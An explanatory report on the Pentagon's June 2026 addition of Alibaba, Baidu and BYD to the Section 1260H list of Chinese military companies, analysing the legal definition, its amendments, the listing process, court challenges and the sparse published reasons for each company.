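# The Pentagon's June 2026 listing of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies

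## What did the Pentagon announce in June 2026?

On 8 June 2026 the US Department of Defense added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China's best-known companies, to its public list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Congress ordered the list in Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2021, one of the yearly laws that set US defense policy, so lawyers and journalists call it the 1260H list. The Pentagon must update it at least once a year until the end of 2030. The previous edition was from January 2025.

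The Pentagon announced the list in a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The notice went on public display on 8 June and was published on 10 June as 91 FR 35189, which is why some law firms date the list to 10 June. In the *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, the Deputy Secretary of Defense determines that every company named meets the legal definition of a Chinese military company, that it provides commercial services, manufactures, produces or exports, and that it operates directly or indirectly in the United States. The notice does not name the deputy secretary, but the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military* (2026) identifies him as Steve Feinberg.

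The Pentagon gives its reasons in a few lines after each name. The reasons for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are two sentences each and are based on ties to two Chinese government bodies, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

### The three companies

Alibaba Group, based in Hangzhou, runs China's largest online shopping business and its largest cloud-computing service, which rents computing power and storage to other companies. It also develops Qwen, a family of AI models that anyone can download and run. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

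Baidu, based in Beijing, operates China's leading search engine. It was among the first Chinese companies to release a chatbot like ChatGPT, built on its Ernie models. It also sells cloud and AI services to businesses and runs a fleet of driverless taxis. Its shares trade on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong.

BYD, based in Shenzhen, started out making rechargeable batteries and became China's top maker of electric cars. Its shares trade in Hong Kong and Shenzhen. *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms to 1260H* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, includes BYD, Alibaba and Baidu among the companies newly added to the Pentagon's list that have depositary shares or receipts available to US investors, which are certificates that represent shares held abroad.

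None of the three is state-owned or known for making arms. The Associated Press report in ABC News, *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026), describes the list as now covering well-known private businesses that people do not usually associate with the defense sector. The Pentagon had already listed Tencent, the owner of the WeChat messaging app, in 2025, so three of China's AI champions now carry the label, according to Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military* (2026).

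### The state bodies behind the abbreviations

Four Chinese institutions recur throughout the notice, and they differ a great deal in how close they stand to soldiers and weapons.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces, including its army, navy, air force and missile forces. It answers to the Central Military Commission of the Chinese Communist Party.

SASTIND, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense, oversees research and production in the arms industry. Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Update* (2026), another law firm's note, describes it as China's defense science agency. A company that develops or builds weapons in China will deal with it.

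MIIT, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, has much broader responsibilities. It oversees industrial and technology policy for the whole economy, licenses internet services and approves new car models for sale, so any large internet company or carmaker in China routinely deals with it. The ministry also awards honorary titles that can bring government support, including "Little Giant", for small and medium-sized firms with promising technology, and "Single Champion", for manufacturers that lead the market in one product. The Pentagon often cites these titles when explaining why it listed other companies.

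SASAC, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, acts as the shareholder of the enterprises that belong to China's central government. According to the Pentagon's notice, it directly owns and controls AVIC, which builds China's fighter jets; Norinco, which makes tanks and artillery; the phone company China Mobile; the offshore oil producer CNOOC; and China Three Gorges, which runs hydroelectric dams. A reference to SASAC alone therefore doesn't show whether a link is to a weapons maker, a telephone network, or simply the office that manages the government's shareholdings.

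The Pentagon calls Alibaba, Baidu and BYD "military-civil fusion" contributors to China's defense industrial base, but its entries for them name neither the PLA nor SASTIND.

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of breaking down barriers between the civilian economy and the military so that each can use the other's technology, research and factories. President Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy. The lawyers Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) write in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* that the state may, for example, direct civilian companies to do research with military uses, encourage or require them to pass technology to defense programs, or build their supply chains into military logistics. According to the military news site Task & Purpose, the Pentagon's most recent yearly report on China's military describes the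 policy as part of a "whole-of-nation effort" to strengthen the armed forces. The 1260H list reflects concern about this policy. When the Pentagon updated the list in 2025, it said that the Chinese military seeks advanced technology from companies, universities and research programs that "appear to be civilian entities".

There is good evidence that the policy has results. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied the PLA's purchases of AI-related goods and services. Close to three-quarters of the 338 entities it analyzed were firms that reported no state ownership, and these firms won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups in the data. This does not settle the case of any one company, though. Two-thirds of those private vendors were founded after 2010, whereas Alibaba, Baidu and BYD all date from 2000 or earlier and had grown large on civilian customers long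 before the current AI boom.

### The rest of the update

The three companies are among 188 entities on the list, according to the Pentagon's press release, *DOW Releases List of Chinese Military Companies in Accordance With Section 1260H*. (DOW stands for Department of War, a name the department now also uses.) Compared with January 2025, the Pentagon added 65 entities and removed 10, according to a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military* (2026). Of the 65, 17 are parent companies with their own entries, and 48 are subsidiaries of companies that were already on the list.

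| Sector | New parent companies |
|---|---|
| Internet and AI | Alibaba, Baidu |
| Electric cars and batteries | BYD, NIO, CALB, EVE Energy |
| Solar panels | JA Solar, Trina Solar |
| Displays and optical components | BOE, Tianma, Innolight |
| Drones, robots and sensors | Autel Technology, Unitree, RoboSense |
| Biotechnology | WuXi AppTec, Novogene |
| Network equipment | TP-Link |

Most of these companies sell consumer goods or supply other businesses. TP-Link makes home internet routers, and Unitree makes walking robots. WuXi AppTec does contract research and manufacturing for drug companies, many of them American. The Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec from the list in November 2026 after a federal court order, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

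In the 17 new entries in the Federal Register notice, the Pentagon alleges a tie to the PLA itself in only five: BOE, Novogene, RoboSense, TP-Link and WuXi AppTec. It cites a Little Giant or Single Champion title in seven, including those for Unitree and both solar companies. TP-Link's entry includes both claims. The other six, for Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, NIO, CALB and Innolight, include neither, although the Pentagon says that SASAC indirectly owns CALB and Innolight.

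The 48 subsidiaries look more like typical military companies. They belong to 15 parent companies, most of which are state-owned groups in aviation, arms, shipping, electronics and telecommunications, and they include several military research institutes. Some are American businesses with Chinese owners. Cirrus, which makes small private planes, and Continental Aerospace Technologies, which makes engines for such planes, are on the list because they belong to AVIC.

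According to WilmerHale, the Pentagon removed the 10 companies because it found that they do not operate in the United States, directly or indirectly, and the law only allows it to list companies that do. Their removal therefore does not show that they have no ties to the Chinese military. Several are subsidiaries of the shipping group COSCO or of CNOOC, both of which are still on the list.

Published counts of the update differ slightly. The Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026), a commentary from an Indian policy institute, reports that the list grew from 134 entities to 188, a net gain of 54, although 65 additions and 10 removals should give 55. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) reports more than 20 new parent companies instead of 17. Goodwin counted WuXi AppTec and 27 other new entities. The counts probably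 differ because the notice does not mark which entries are new. Counting them requires comparing two long lists, and some companies changed their names between the two while others moved from under a parent company to their own entry. WilmerHale's figures are easier to check because the firm printed every name behind them. The differences do not affect Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, which were all new in June, apart from their appearance on a nearly identical list that the Pentagon posted and quickly withdrew in February.

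### What kind of decision it was

A place on the 1260H list is an administrative label, not a criminal charge or a general sanction. No prosecutor accused the three companies of an offense, and no court weighed evidence before the Pentagon acted. Americans may still buy from Alibaba, advertise on Baidu or own shares in BYD, and Morrison Foerster states that a listing does not by itself prohibit commercial dealings with the company. Section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish names. DLA Piper (2026) notes that an older law, Section 1237 of the NDAA for fiscal year 1999, went further by letting the president use emergency economic powers against companies on a similar list.

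From 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign contracts with listed companies, and Congress has tied further restrictions to the list in later laws. The Pentagon also left open, in its press release, possible action against the same companies under other laws.

Much of the news coverage made the announcement sound more specific than it was. The Straits Times headline said the Pentagon had accused the three companies of "aiding China's military". The Washington Examiner wrote that listed companies provide services or goods "to their military", but those words are not in the notice, which requires only that a company do business of some kind. A company can fit the legal definition through its ties to a government ministry without having sold anything to the Chinese military. Separate evidence would be needed to show whether Alibaba, Baidu or BYD has done so. What penalties, if any, should follow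 is also a separate question.

Alibaba and Baidu rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of overstretching the idea of national security to target Chinese businesses. The dispute came at an awkward time for both governments, weeks after President Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing. The companies could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, by sending it a statement and evidence that the listing lacked a sufficient basis or that circumstances had changed, or they could sue. WuXi AppTec sued within days.

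## What makes a firm a "Chinese military company" in US law?

To put a company on the 1260H list, the Pentagon has to find that the company operates in the United States, does business of some kind, and has a qualifying connection to the Chinese state. A company has that connection if it is tied to one of the state bodies named in the law or counts as a military-civil fusion contributor.

### US operations and commercial activity

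The law covers companies that operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States or its territories. Some cases are easy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2025) that Hesai, a Shanghai company that makes laser sensors for cars, has a California subsidiary with offices in Palo Alto and Detroit. "Indirectly" is vaguer, and DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) advises clients to check whether joint ventures and subsidiaries based overseas could count.

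The Pentagon's notice contains no facts about any company's American operations, and the deputy secretary makes a single finding for the whole list. The condition that a company operate in the United States does have some effect, since WilmerHale gives it as the reason for the ten removals in June.

The business condition covers any company "engaged in providing commercial services, manufacturing, producing, or exporting". Congress used almost the same words in 1998. The condition excludes army units and ministries that don't trade, and a separate clause excludes individuals, but it is hard to think of a real company that wouldn't meet it.

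### Ties to a named state body

Nearly every dispute is about a company's connection to the Chinese state. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the current wording in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026). Under Section 1260H(g)(2)(B)(i)(I), a company qualifies if a body named in the provision owns it, controls it or is its beneficial owner (the body gets the benefits of ownership although someone else holds the shares). A company also qualifies if it is "affiliated with" such a body or acts as its agent, officially or unofficially.

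The named bodies are:

- the PLA, other military and paramilitary forces, and any organization under the Central Military Commission;
- the police, border control and other security forces, including the People's Armed Police;
- the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency;
- MIIT, SASAC and SASTIND.

One relationship with one of these bodies is enough to make a firm a Chinese military company. Tencent's entry in the Federal Register notice contains a single claim, that it is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA". Quectel, which makes wireless modules, has the same legal status, although its equally short entry alleges a link to MIIT, an industry ministry, rather than to the armed forces.

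Under the current law, a tie to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) or the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) is enough. Some summaries omit this. Morrison Foerster's describes the required tie as one to the People's Liberation Army or another organization under the Central Military Commission, which was true of the 2021 text.

The definition sets no minimum shareholding. The Pentagon wrote that SASAC indirectly owns WuXi AppTec, and its internal report shows what it meant: AVIC, the aircraft maker that SASAC owns, held 5.32% of the company through an investment fund. (In August 2026 a judge found that WuXi AppTec was likely to succeed in its challenge to the listing.)

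The June list relies most on the term "affiliated with", which Congress defined loosely as "in close formal or informal association". That definition settled part of an older dispute. According to Trade Law Daily's *DOD Backs Designation of Lidar Firm as Chinese Military Company in DC* (2025), the version of the law that applied to Hesai's lawsuit left the term undefined. Hesai argued in that case that a company was affiliated with MIIT only if the ministry had effective control over it. The Pentagon argued that a common purpose or shared characteristics could be enough, judged from the "total context" of a company's operations, funding and associations.

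Hesai's reading is no longer tenable under the new definition, because an informal association falls far short of control. The Pentagon's reading does not fit perfectly either, since two organizations can share a purpose without being close. Congress did not specify how close they must be, or how many steps an "indirect" affiliation may have.

### Military-civil fusion contributors

The other way onto the list is to be "a military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Congress set out eight grounds for classifying a firm this way in 2021, and the Pentagon used four of them in June 2026.

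| Ground in (g)(3) | What the 2021 text covered | Example from the June 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| (A) State assistance | Knowingly receiving help from the government or the Communist Party through science and technology efforts begun under China's military industrial planning apparatus | JA Solar |
| (B) Affiliation | Affiliation with MIIT, including research partnerships and projects | Alibaba, Baidu and BYD |
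| (C) SASTIND | Assistance, operational direction or policy guidance from SASTIND | None |
| (D) Defense enterprise | A formal "defense enterprise" label from China's cabinet, the State Council | None |
| (E) Zone | Location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, affiliation with one, or state help through one | Trina Solar |
| (F) License | A military production license, such as a permit to develop or make weapons | Geosun |
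| (G) Advertising | Advertising on Chinese platforms for buying military equipment | None |
| (H) Catch-all | Any other entity the Secretary of Defense considers appropriate | None |

Some of the grounds are much stronger evidence of military work than others. A company needs a production license to make weapons or military equipment, so having one is a fairly direct sign that it makes them or intends to. An address in an enterprise zone is weaker evidence, because a company may have gone there for cheap land or tax relief. The notice cites a zone for six companies and a license only for Geosun.

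The Pentagon did not need the catch-all in (H) for its June listings. The clause looks unlimited, but analysts at CSET, the Georgetown research center, expected courts to limit it under the ordinary rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things similar to the specific ones before it.

In 2024, Congress widened the affiliation ground to include SASAC and the PLA, and the Pentagon's citations list SASTIND and the Ministry of State Security as separate items. As a result, the same tie often counts twice. For example, affiliation with MIIT is both a tie to a named body and one of the grounds for contributor status. Only four entries in the June notice (Autel Technology, Autel Robotics, JA Solar and RoboSense) rely on contributor status alone.

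The phrase "to the Chinese defense industrial base" may be a separate requirement, which could matter in court. If it is, the Pentagon must show both that a company meets one of the eight grounds and that it contributes to China's arms industry. When the Pentagon first listed Hesai, it considered meeting a ground sufficient. When it listed Hesai again in October 2024, it made two separate findings. The district court in Hesai's case held that the contribution requirement is separate. Judge Garcia (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, left the question undecided because both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to make the contribution finding.

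The Pentagon can list a company for its ties to a body named in the law without showing that the company contributes to the arms industry. Under the 2021 text, it could list a company over ties to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) only by calling it a contributor to that industry. It can now cite the MIIT affiliation alone, as it did for Quectel.

### Little Giants and Single Champions

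The Pentagon mostly uses the state-assistance ground for industrial awards, although it sounds as if it concerns weapons programs. In the June notice, 19 entries cite a Little Giant or Single Champion title, and those for JA Solar and Guizhou Aviation Tech cite both. The notice gives no other reason for listing JA Solar and Autel Robotics.

MIIT awards both titles. Many Little Giants make a component or material that China would otherwise import, while Single Champions can be very large companies. Local governments often pay bonuses to winners, and banks treat them as good borrowers.

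By the end of 2024 the ministry had named more than 14,000 Little Giants and more than 1,500 Single Champions. Most of these firms probably have no operations in the United States, so the Pentagon could not list them. But because so many firms hold these titles, a title is weak evidence that a particular firm works with the military.

The Pentagon counts such awards because it considers the agency that grants them part of China's military planning apparatus. That agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, is China's economic planning agency and had recognized the drone maker DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". In its report on DJI, the Pentagon wrote that the agency does economic planning for a defense mobilization commission and has a connection to the Central Military Commission. It then relied on a news article which reported that there were 1,636 such centers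 and that they receive tax breaks, cash subsidies and money from state funds. DJI replied that it had never received anything through the award, but the appeals court found the Pentagon's inference reasonable.

In 2024 Congress made the argument easier by naming the Single Champion title in the law. The Pentagon also describes this ground for listing more broadly than the 2021 text does. It now includes help through research or industrial programs as well as science and technology programs, and the programs need only be "related to" the military planning apparatus or further its objectives.

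### How the definition changed

The definition has changed from one law to the next, and not only by expanding. Congress started in 1998 with Section 1237 of the NDAA for fiscal year 1999, which required the Pentagon to identify "Communist Chinese military companies" in the United States. The term covered companies listed in certain Defense Intelligence Agency publications and active businesses that the PLA owned or controlled. The sponsors wanted Americans to know whether their money was funding the PLA.

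By 2004 Congress thought this definition too narrow. A House committee complained in a report that it missed "a class of firms engaged in Chinese military modernization". Congress therefore amended the law to cover companies affiliated with the PLA or any Chinese government ministry, and companies in China's defense industry. The new definition was very broad but had little effect for years, because the Pentagon did not release a list until June 2020.

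Section 1260H, which came from an amendment by Representative Liz Cheney, followed in January 2021 and was narrower than the 1999 act in some respects. Congress replaced the general reference to ministries with a test of whether the PLA or another body under the Central Military Commission owned or controlled a firm or used it as an agent. It also left out the 1999 act's express mention of the police and intelligence services. CSET called the new definition "significantly narrower" in this respect and thought the new list might be shorter than the old one. The main addition was the contributor category, under which firms could still be listed for ties to one ministry, MIIT.

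CSET also warned in 2021 that the meaning of "affiliated with" was hard to determine, and suggested that Congress define the term or choose a more precise one. Congress later defined it, but the definition is still imprecise.

The amendments that matter for the June 2026 list took effect on 23 December 2024, in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. Affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had counted since 2021, but only for "military-civil fusion contributors". Congress made affiliation with any body named in the law sufficient, and added the police, the Ministry of State Security, MIIT, the state-owned assets regulator (SASAC) and the defense industry regulator (SASTIND) to the named bodies. It also ordered the Pentagon to publish a justification for listing each company.

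The next list came out two weeks later, on 7 January 2025, too soon to show the effect. It gave no reasons, and the Pentagon's report on DJI for that list, dated 6 December, still used the old wording. Apart from the version the Pentagon posted and withdrew in February, the June 2026 list is the first with a published reason beside each company.

In July 2025 the House Armed Services Committee voted to extend the list to state-owned enterprises operating outside China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Backs Expanding Pentagon's 1260H List* (2025). Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data, reports that the final NDAA for fiscal year 2026 extends the list to affiliated firms outside China. The August 2026 court rulings describe the definition without mentioning such a change, so it is unclear how much Congress changed it.

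### One company under both wordings

Silver Heron Optics, an invented company, illustrates the effect of the 2024 amendments. It makes camera lenses for phones and cars and sells them in America through a subsidiary in California. Its founder owns most of the shares, and it has never sold anything to the Chinese military.

| Fact about Silver Heron | Under the 2021 wording | Under the 2024 wording |
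|---|---|---|
| It makes lenses and sells them through its California subsidiary | Meets the conditions on business and US operations | Same |
| It shares a laboratory with a carmaker that SASAC owns | Irrelevant, because SASAC is not in the definition | Possibly an indirect affiliation with SASAC, which would be enough by itself |
| MIIT named it a Single Champion | Arguable: the Pentagon must connect the title to military planners, or treat it as affiliation with MIIT | Covered by name |
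| It takes part in an MIIT research project | Covered as affiliation with MIIT, but only if the company is a contributor to the defense industrial base | Covered as a tie to a named body, with no need to mention the defense industrial base |

Suppose the laboratory is Silver Heron's only connection to the state. In 2021 the Pentagon would have had almost no basis for listing the company except the catch-all ground. Today it could give as its only reason that the company is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC". Silver Heron could still dispute the word "close" in court, arguing that sharing a laboratory with one of SASAC's many companies is not a close association with SASAC itself, and it might win. In 2021 it could have pointed out that the law did not mention SASAC at all.

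If the research project is the only connection, less has changed, because a company working with MIIT was already at risk of being listed in 2021. The Pentagon cites both SASAC and MIIT for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. Its SASAC claims depend on the 2024 amendments, but its MIIT claims use a ground that has been in Section 1260H from the beginning.

### How the Pentagon makes the list

The law gives the decision to the Secretary of Defense, who must base it on the most recent information available. The 2021 text allowed, but did not require, the secretary to consult other agencies. The deputy secretary signed off on the June list, and the Pentagon's acquisition office issued it. Congress can also push for particular firms to be listed. In July 2025 the House committee endorsed an amendment that would have required the Pentagon to decide whether two display makers, BOE and Tianma, qualified, and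 both were on the list a year later.

Each short public entry may have a much longer file behind it. WuXi AppTec's one-sentence entry summarizes an internal report of more than 20 pages, dated 29 May 2026. The company first saw parts of that report after suing.

Every year the Pentagon must send classified and unclassified versions of the list to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees and, at the same time, publish the unclassified version in the Federal Register. It must also justify each addition or removal. DLA Piper points out that the June notice contains no reasons for the ten removals. If a company sues, the 2024 amendments let the government show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company. In DJI's case, the Pentagon blacked out its whole explanation of how the company contributes to the defense industrial base, leaving only the heading.

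Section 1260H does not require the Pentagon to warn a company before listing it. The Pentagon listed DJI in October 2022, January 2024 and January 2025, each time without advance notice. Hesai found out about its first listing from the published list.

The Pentagon may now have to show firms its unclassified evidence and let them respond before it makes a final decision, which the statute does not require. On 18 August 2026, ten weeks after the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, the appeals court ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that the Constitution entitled Hesai to both steps. The Pentagon can postpone them only if it shows a specific need to do so.

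A listed company can ask the Pentagon to reconsider. The Pentagon first published instructions for this in January 2025, probably because of lawsuits over earlier listings, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List*. The company must name a representative and send a detailed explanation, with evidence, of why the Pentagon should remove it. The June notice does not guarantee a hearing or set a deadline for an answer.

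Before there was a formal process, companies had tried to persuade the Pentagon to remove them from the list, with little success. DJI petitioned for removal after its first listing, and the Pentagon refused. Hesai sent a detailed letter and a sworn statement from its chief executive in March 2024, then sued in May. That October the Pentagon removed Hesai and immediately relisted it, citing four grounds instead of one.

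## What exactly does the Pentagon say about Alibaba, Baidu and BYD?

In the Federal Register notice, the Pentagon claims that Alibaba is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC", the commission that manages the central government's companies. It also claims that an affiliation with MIIT, the industry ministry, makes Alibaba a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's arms industry. Baidu's entry is identical apart from the name. BYD's entry has the same structure but more claims.

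### Alibaba and Baidu

The SASAC claim is based on the first route onto the list, a tie to a state body named in the law. Since "affiliated" means "in close formal or informal association", the Pentagon is claiming that Alibaba and Baidu each have a close association with SASAC through a third party, which it does not identify.

The Pentagon does not claim that SASAC owns or controls any part of Alibaba or Baidu. This is probably deliberate, because it does allege indirect ownership in many other cases, including that of WuXi AppTec, where it cites a small stake held through a fund. If it had found a similar stake in Alibaba or Baidu, it would probably have made the same claim.

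The only fact the Pentagon offers for calling Alibaba or Baidu a "contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base" is the company's affiliation with MIIT. It gives no example of anything either company contributed. The claim is therefore less serious than it sounds. The label suggests a company that supplies arms makers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had accused the companies of supporting the Chinese military.

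The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in its summary that the three companies contributed "through projects with" MIIT, but the Pentagon mentions no projects. The phrase probably comes from the statute, under which research partnerships and projects count as affiliation with MIIT. The Pentagon may be relying on a project, but it could equally mean a seat on a technical committee or some other connection.

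The Pentagon uses MIIT only to support the contributor label, which could matter in court. It could also have cited the ministry as a named state body, as it did for Huawei and Quectel, without having to mention the defense industry. US courts normally judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. So if a court rejected the SASAC claim, the Pentagon would have to defend the contributor label, unless its internal report gives further grounds. It might then have to show a real contribution to China's defense industry, as the district court required in Hesai's case.

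The same two sentences appear in the entry for SenseTime, a Chinese AI company known for facial recognition that was already on the list. The Pentagon seems to have assembled many entries from stock phrases, and not always carefully. It writes that the gene-sequencing company BGI is "directly with the PLA", leaving out a word, and one of its citations for the security company Knownsec omits part of the clause number. Small differences between entries may therefore mean less than they seem to.

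### BYD

The Pentagon says that BYD is "directly and indirectly affiliated with SASAC" and indirectly affiliated with MIIT. It also calls BYD a contributor because of its affiliation with MIIT and its connection to a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, an area set up to bring civilian and defense businesses together.

The notice does not explain what makes the SASAC affiliation direct. Only five companies are listed with a direct affiliation, and all of them make electric cars or batteries: BYD, NIO, CALB, CATL and EVE Energy. The reason may therefore be something common in that industry. Chinese battery makers sell to state-owned car groups and sometimes set up joint ventures with them, and some of those groups belong to SASAC. But that would more naturally be an indirect tie, because the business partner is the car group, not the commission that owns it.

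BYD is the only one of the three companies for which the Pentagon cites MIIT under both routes. Even if the Pentagon lost the arguments about SASAC and about whether BYD contributes to the defense industry, it could still defend the listing on BYD's indirect affiliation with MIIT.

The zone claim about BYD is vague even by the notice's standards. The Pentagon says that BOE, Hesai, Trina Solar and the drone maker JOUAV each reside in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, but that BYD, like DJI, "resides in or is affiliated with" one. That wording repeats two alternatives from the statute without choosing between them, so BYD might have a factory in a zone or only a looser connection to one. The Pentagon doesn't name the zone or the city. It may mean the same place for BYD and DJI, since both have their headquarters in Shenzhen, but BYD also has plants in many other Chinese cities.

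### How the reasons compare with those for other companies

The table shows the three companies alongside five others on the list. CATL is the world's largest maker of electric car batteries, and RoboSense makes laser sensors.

| Company | Claimed tie to a named state body | Claimed ground for contributor status |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
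| BYD | Directly and indirectly affiliated with SASAC; indirectly affiliated with MIIT | Affiliated with MIIT; in or affiliated with an enterprise zone |
| Tencent | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None |
| CATL | Directly and indirectly affiliated with SASAC; indirectly affiliated with MIIT | None |
| Unitree | Indirectly owned by and indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Little Giant title |
| RoboSense | None | Affiliated with the PLA |
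| TP-Link | Directly affiliated with the PLA | Single Champion title |

Tencent's entry is shorter than Alibaba's but more serious, because its only claim is about the armed forces. TP-Link's is more serious still, because the Pentagon calls its tie to the PLA direct. The Pentagon alleges that CATL, BYD's main rival in batteries, has the same ties to SASAC and MIIT as BYD, but doesn't call CATL a contributor.

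The Pentagon says SASAC indirectly owns Unitree, a young robot maker, but makes no such claim about Alibaba. This may be because the companies raised money differently. If a small stake held through a fund counts as indirect ownership, a Chinese start-up that raised money at home in recent years is more likely to have a state-backed shareholder than Alibaba or Baidu, which got much of their early funding from foreign investors.

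The Pentagon alleges a tie to the PLA in 24 of the notice's 80 entries. The other 56 companies include AVIC, which builds China's fighter jets, and China State Shipbuilding Corporation, which builds warships for the Chinese navy. The Pentagon's only stated reason for listing the shipbuilder is that SASAC indirectly owns it. Since one tie is enough under the law, the Pentagon evidently doesn't publish every tie it knows about. The lack of a PLA claim in the entries for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon considers them unconnected to the armed forces.

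Still, Alibaba's and Baidu's entries are among the thinnest in the notice. In most entries, the Pentagon cites something more definite than an affiliation with SASAC or MIIT, such as state ownership, a tie to the military or security services, an industrial title, a zone or a weapons license. It cites nothing of the kind for eight companies: Alibaba, Baidu, CATL, Huawei, NIO, Quectel, SenseTime and the memory-chip maker CXMT. BYD would also be in this group without the zone claim. A thin entry doesn't necessarily mean the US government has little evidence, since it has treated Huawei as a security threat for years and has published far more about it elsewhere.

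### What "indirectly affiliated" could mean

An indirect affiliation needs at least one intermediary between the company and the state body. SASAC owns roughly 100 large groups, including phone companies, oil producers, airlines and carmakers, so there are many possible intermediaries. A company might:

- own shares in one of these groups, or in one of its subsidiaries;
- run a joint venture or a laboratory with one;
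- sell one of them cloud computing, software or batteries;
- share a director or senior adviser with one.

Some of these connections are much closer than others. A joint venture to design chips with an arms maker could reasonably count as a close association with that company, while a contract to host a phone company's website is an ordinary sale. In either case, the Pentagon also has to treat a connection to the state-owned company as a connection to SASAC, the commission that holds the company's shares but may know nothing about the deal.

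If routine business with a SASAC company were enough, the term would cover almost every large company in China, and some foreign ones. Volkswagen, for example, builds cars in China with FAW, a carmaker that SASAC owns. Congress presumably included the word "close" to prevent this, but the Pentagon does not say in the notice how it applied the word to Alibaba, Baidu or BYD.

In its notice, the Pentagon identifies SASAC as the commission "of the State Council", China's cabinet, so it means the central commission. Chinese provinces and cities have their own commissions for state-owned assets, which hold stakes in many technology companies. A partnership with a company owned by the city of Hangzhou, where Alibaba is based, would not by itself be a link to SASAC.

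Affiliation with MIIT raises a similar problem, because all three companies must deal with the ministry as a regulator. A license or product approval is hard to describe as a close association. A research program that the ministry funds and directs would be a better example. MIIT also supervises seven universities with long histories of weapons research, including Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Pentagon might regard a laboratory shared with one of them as an indirect affiliation with MIIT, and the link could be militarily important, depending on the research.

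For Alibaba and Baidu, the Pentagon does not say whether the MIIT affiliation is direct or indirect. Alibaba argues in its lawsuit that its designation is unconstitutionally vague, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*.

### What the Pentagon leaves out

In its entries for these three companies, the Pentagon doesn't name any contracts, products, military units, people, research projects or state-owned business partners. It gives no dates and doesn't say how long any of the affiliations have lasted or whether they still exist.

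The Pentagon also doesn't say which parts of the companies concern it. The notice lists subsidiaries under many parent companies, including DJI, Huawei and BGI, but none under Alibaba, Baidu or BYD. Readers can't tell from the notice whether the problem with Alibaba is its cloud service, its Qwen models or its shopping sites. The entries for Alibaba and Baidu don't mention artificial intelligence, and BYD's doesn't mention batteries or the data that modern cars collect. The Pentagon may well be concerned about these things, but it doesn't include them in its published reasons.

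Alibaba had faced a much more specific allegation seven months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) summarized a Financial Times report on a White House national security memo, in which officials claimed that Alibaba had given the Chinese military technical support against targets in the United States. The Pentagon did not repeat this allegation in June. It may have thought the claim unproven, or unnecessary because a tie to a ministry was enough, or it may have wanted to protect secret sources.

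The companies' replies do not always address the Pentagon's claims. Alibaba said that no member of its board has a military affiliation (Stempel and Chiacu, Reuters, 2026), and BYD said that it is "not a military enterprise" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both statements could be true and the companies could still meet the legal definition, because the Pentagon's published claims are about SASAC, MIIT and an enterprise zone. To rebut those claims, a company would have to deny the affiliations or argue that they are not close enough, which is hard without knowing what they are.

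### The internal reports

The two sentences about Alibaba probably summarize a longer internal report, as WuXi AppTec's entry did. Such a report should explain who or what connects Alibaba to SASAC.

Alibaba says that before going to court, it contacted the US side about the designation and sent written material, but the Pentagon did not reply, according to 凤凰网's *阿里巴巴起诉美国防部获胜，特朗普政府一项禁令被叫停* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. It sued on 23 June. Its complaint said that the Pentagon had listed it without substantial evidence or explanation, according to Dang's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over China military blacklist* (2026), an article in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.

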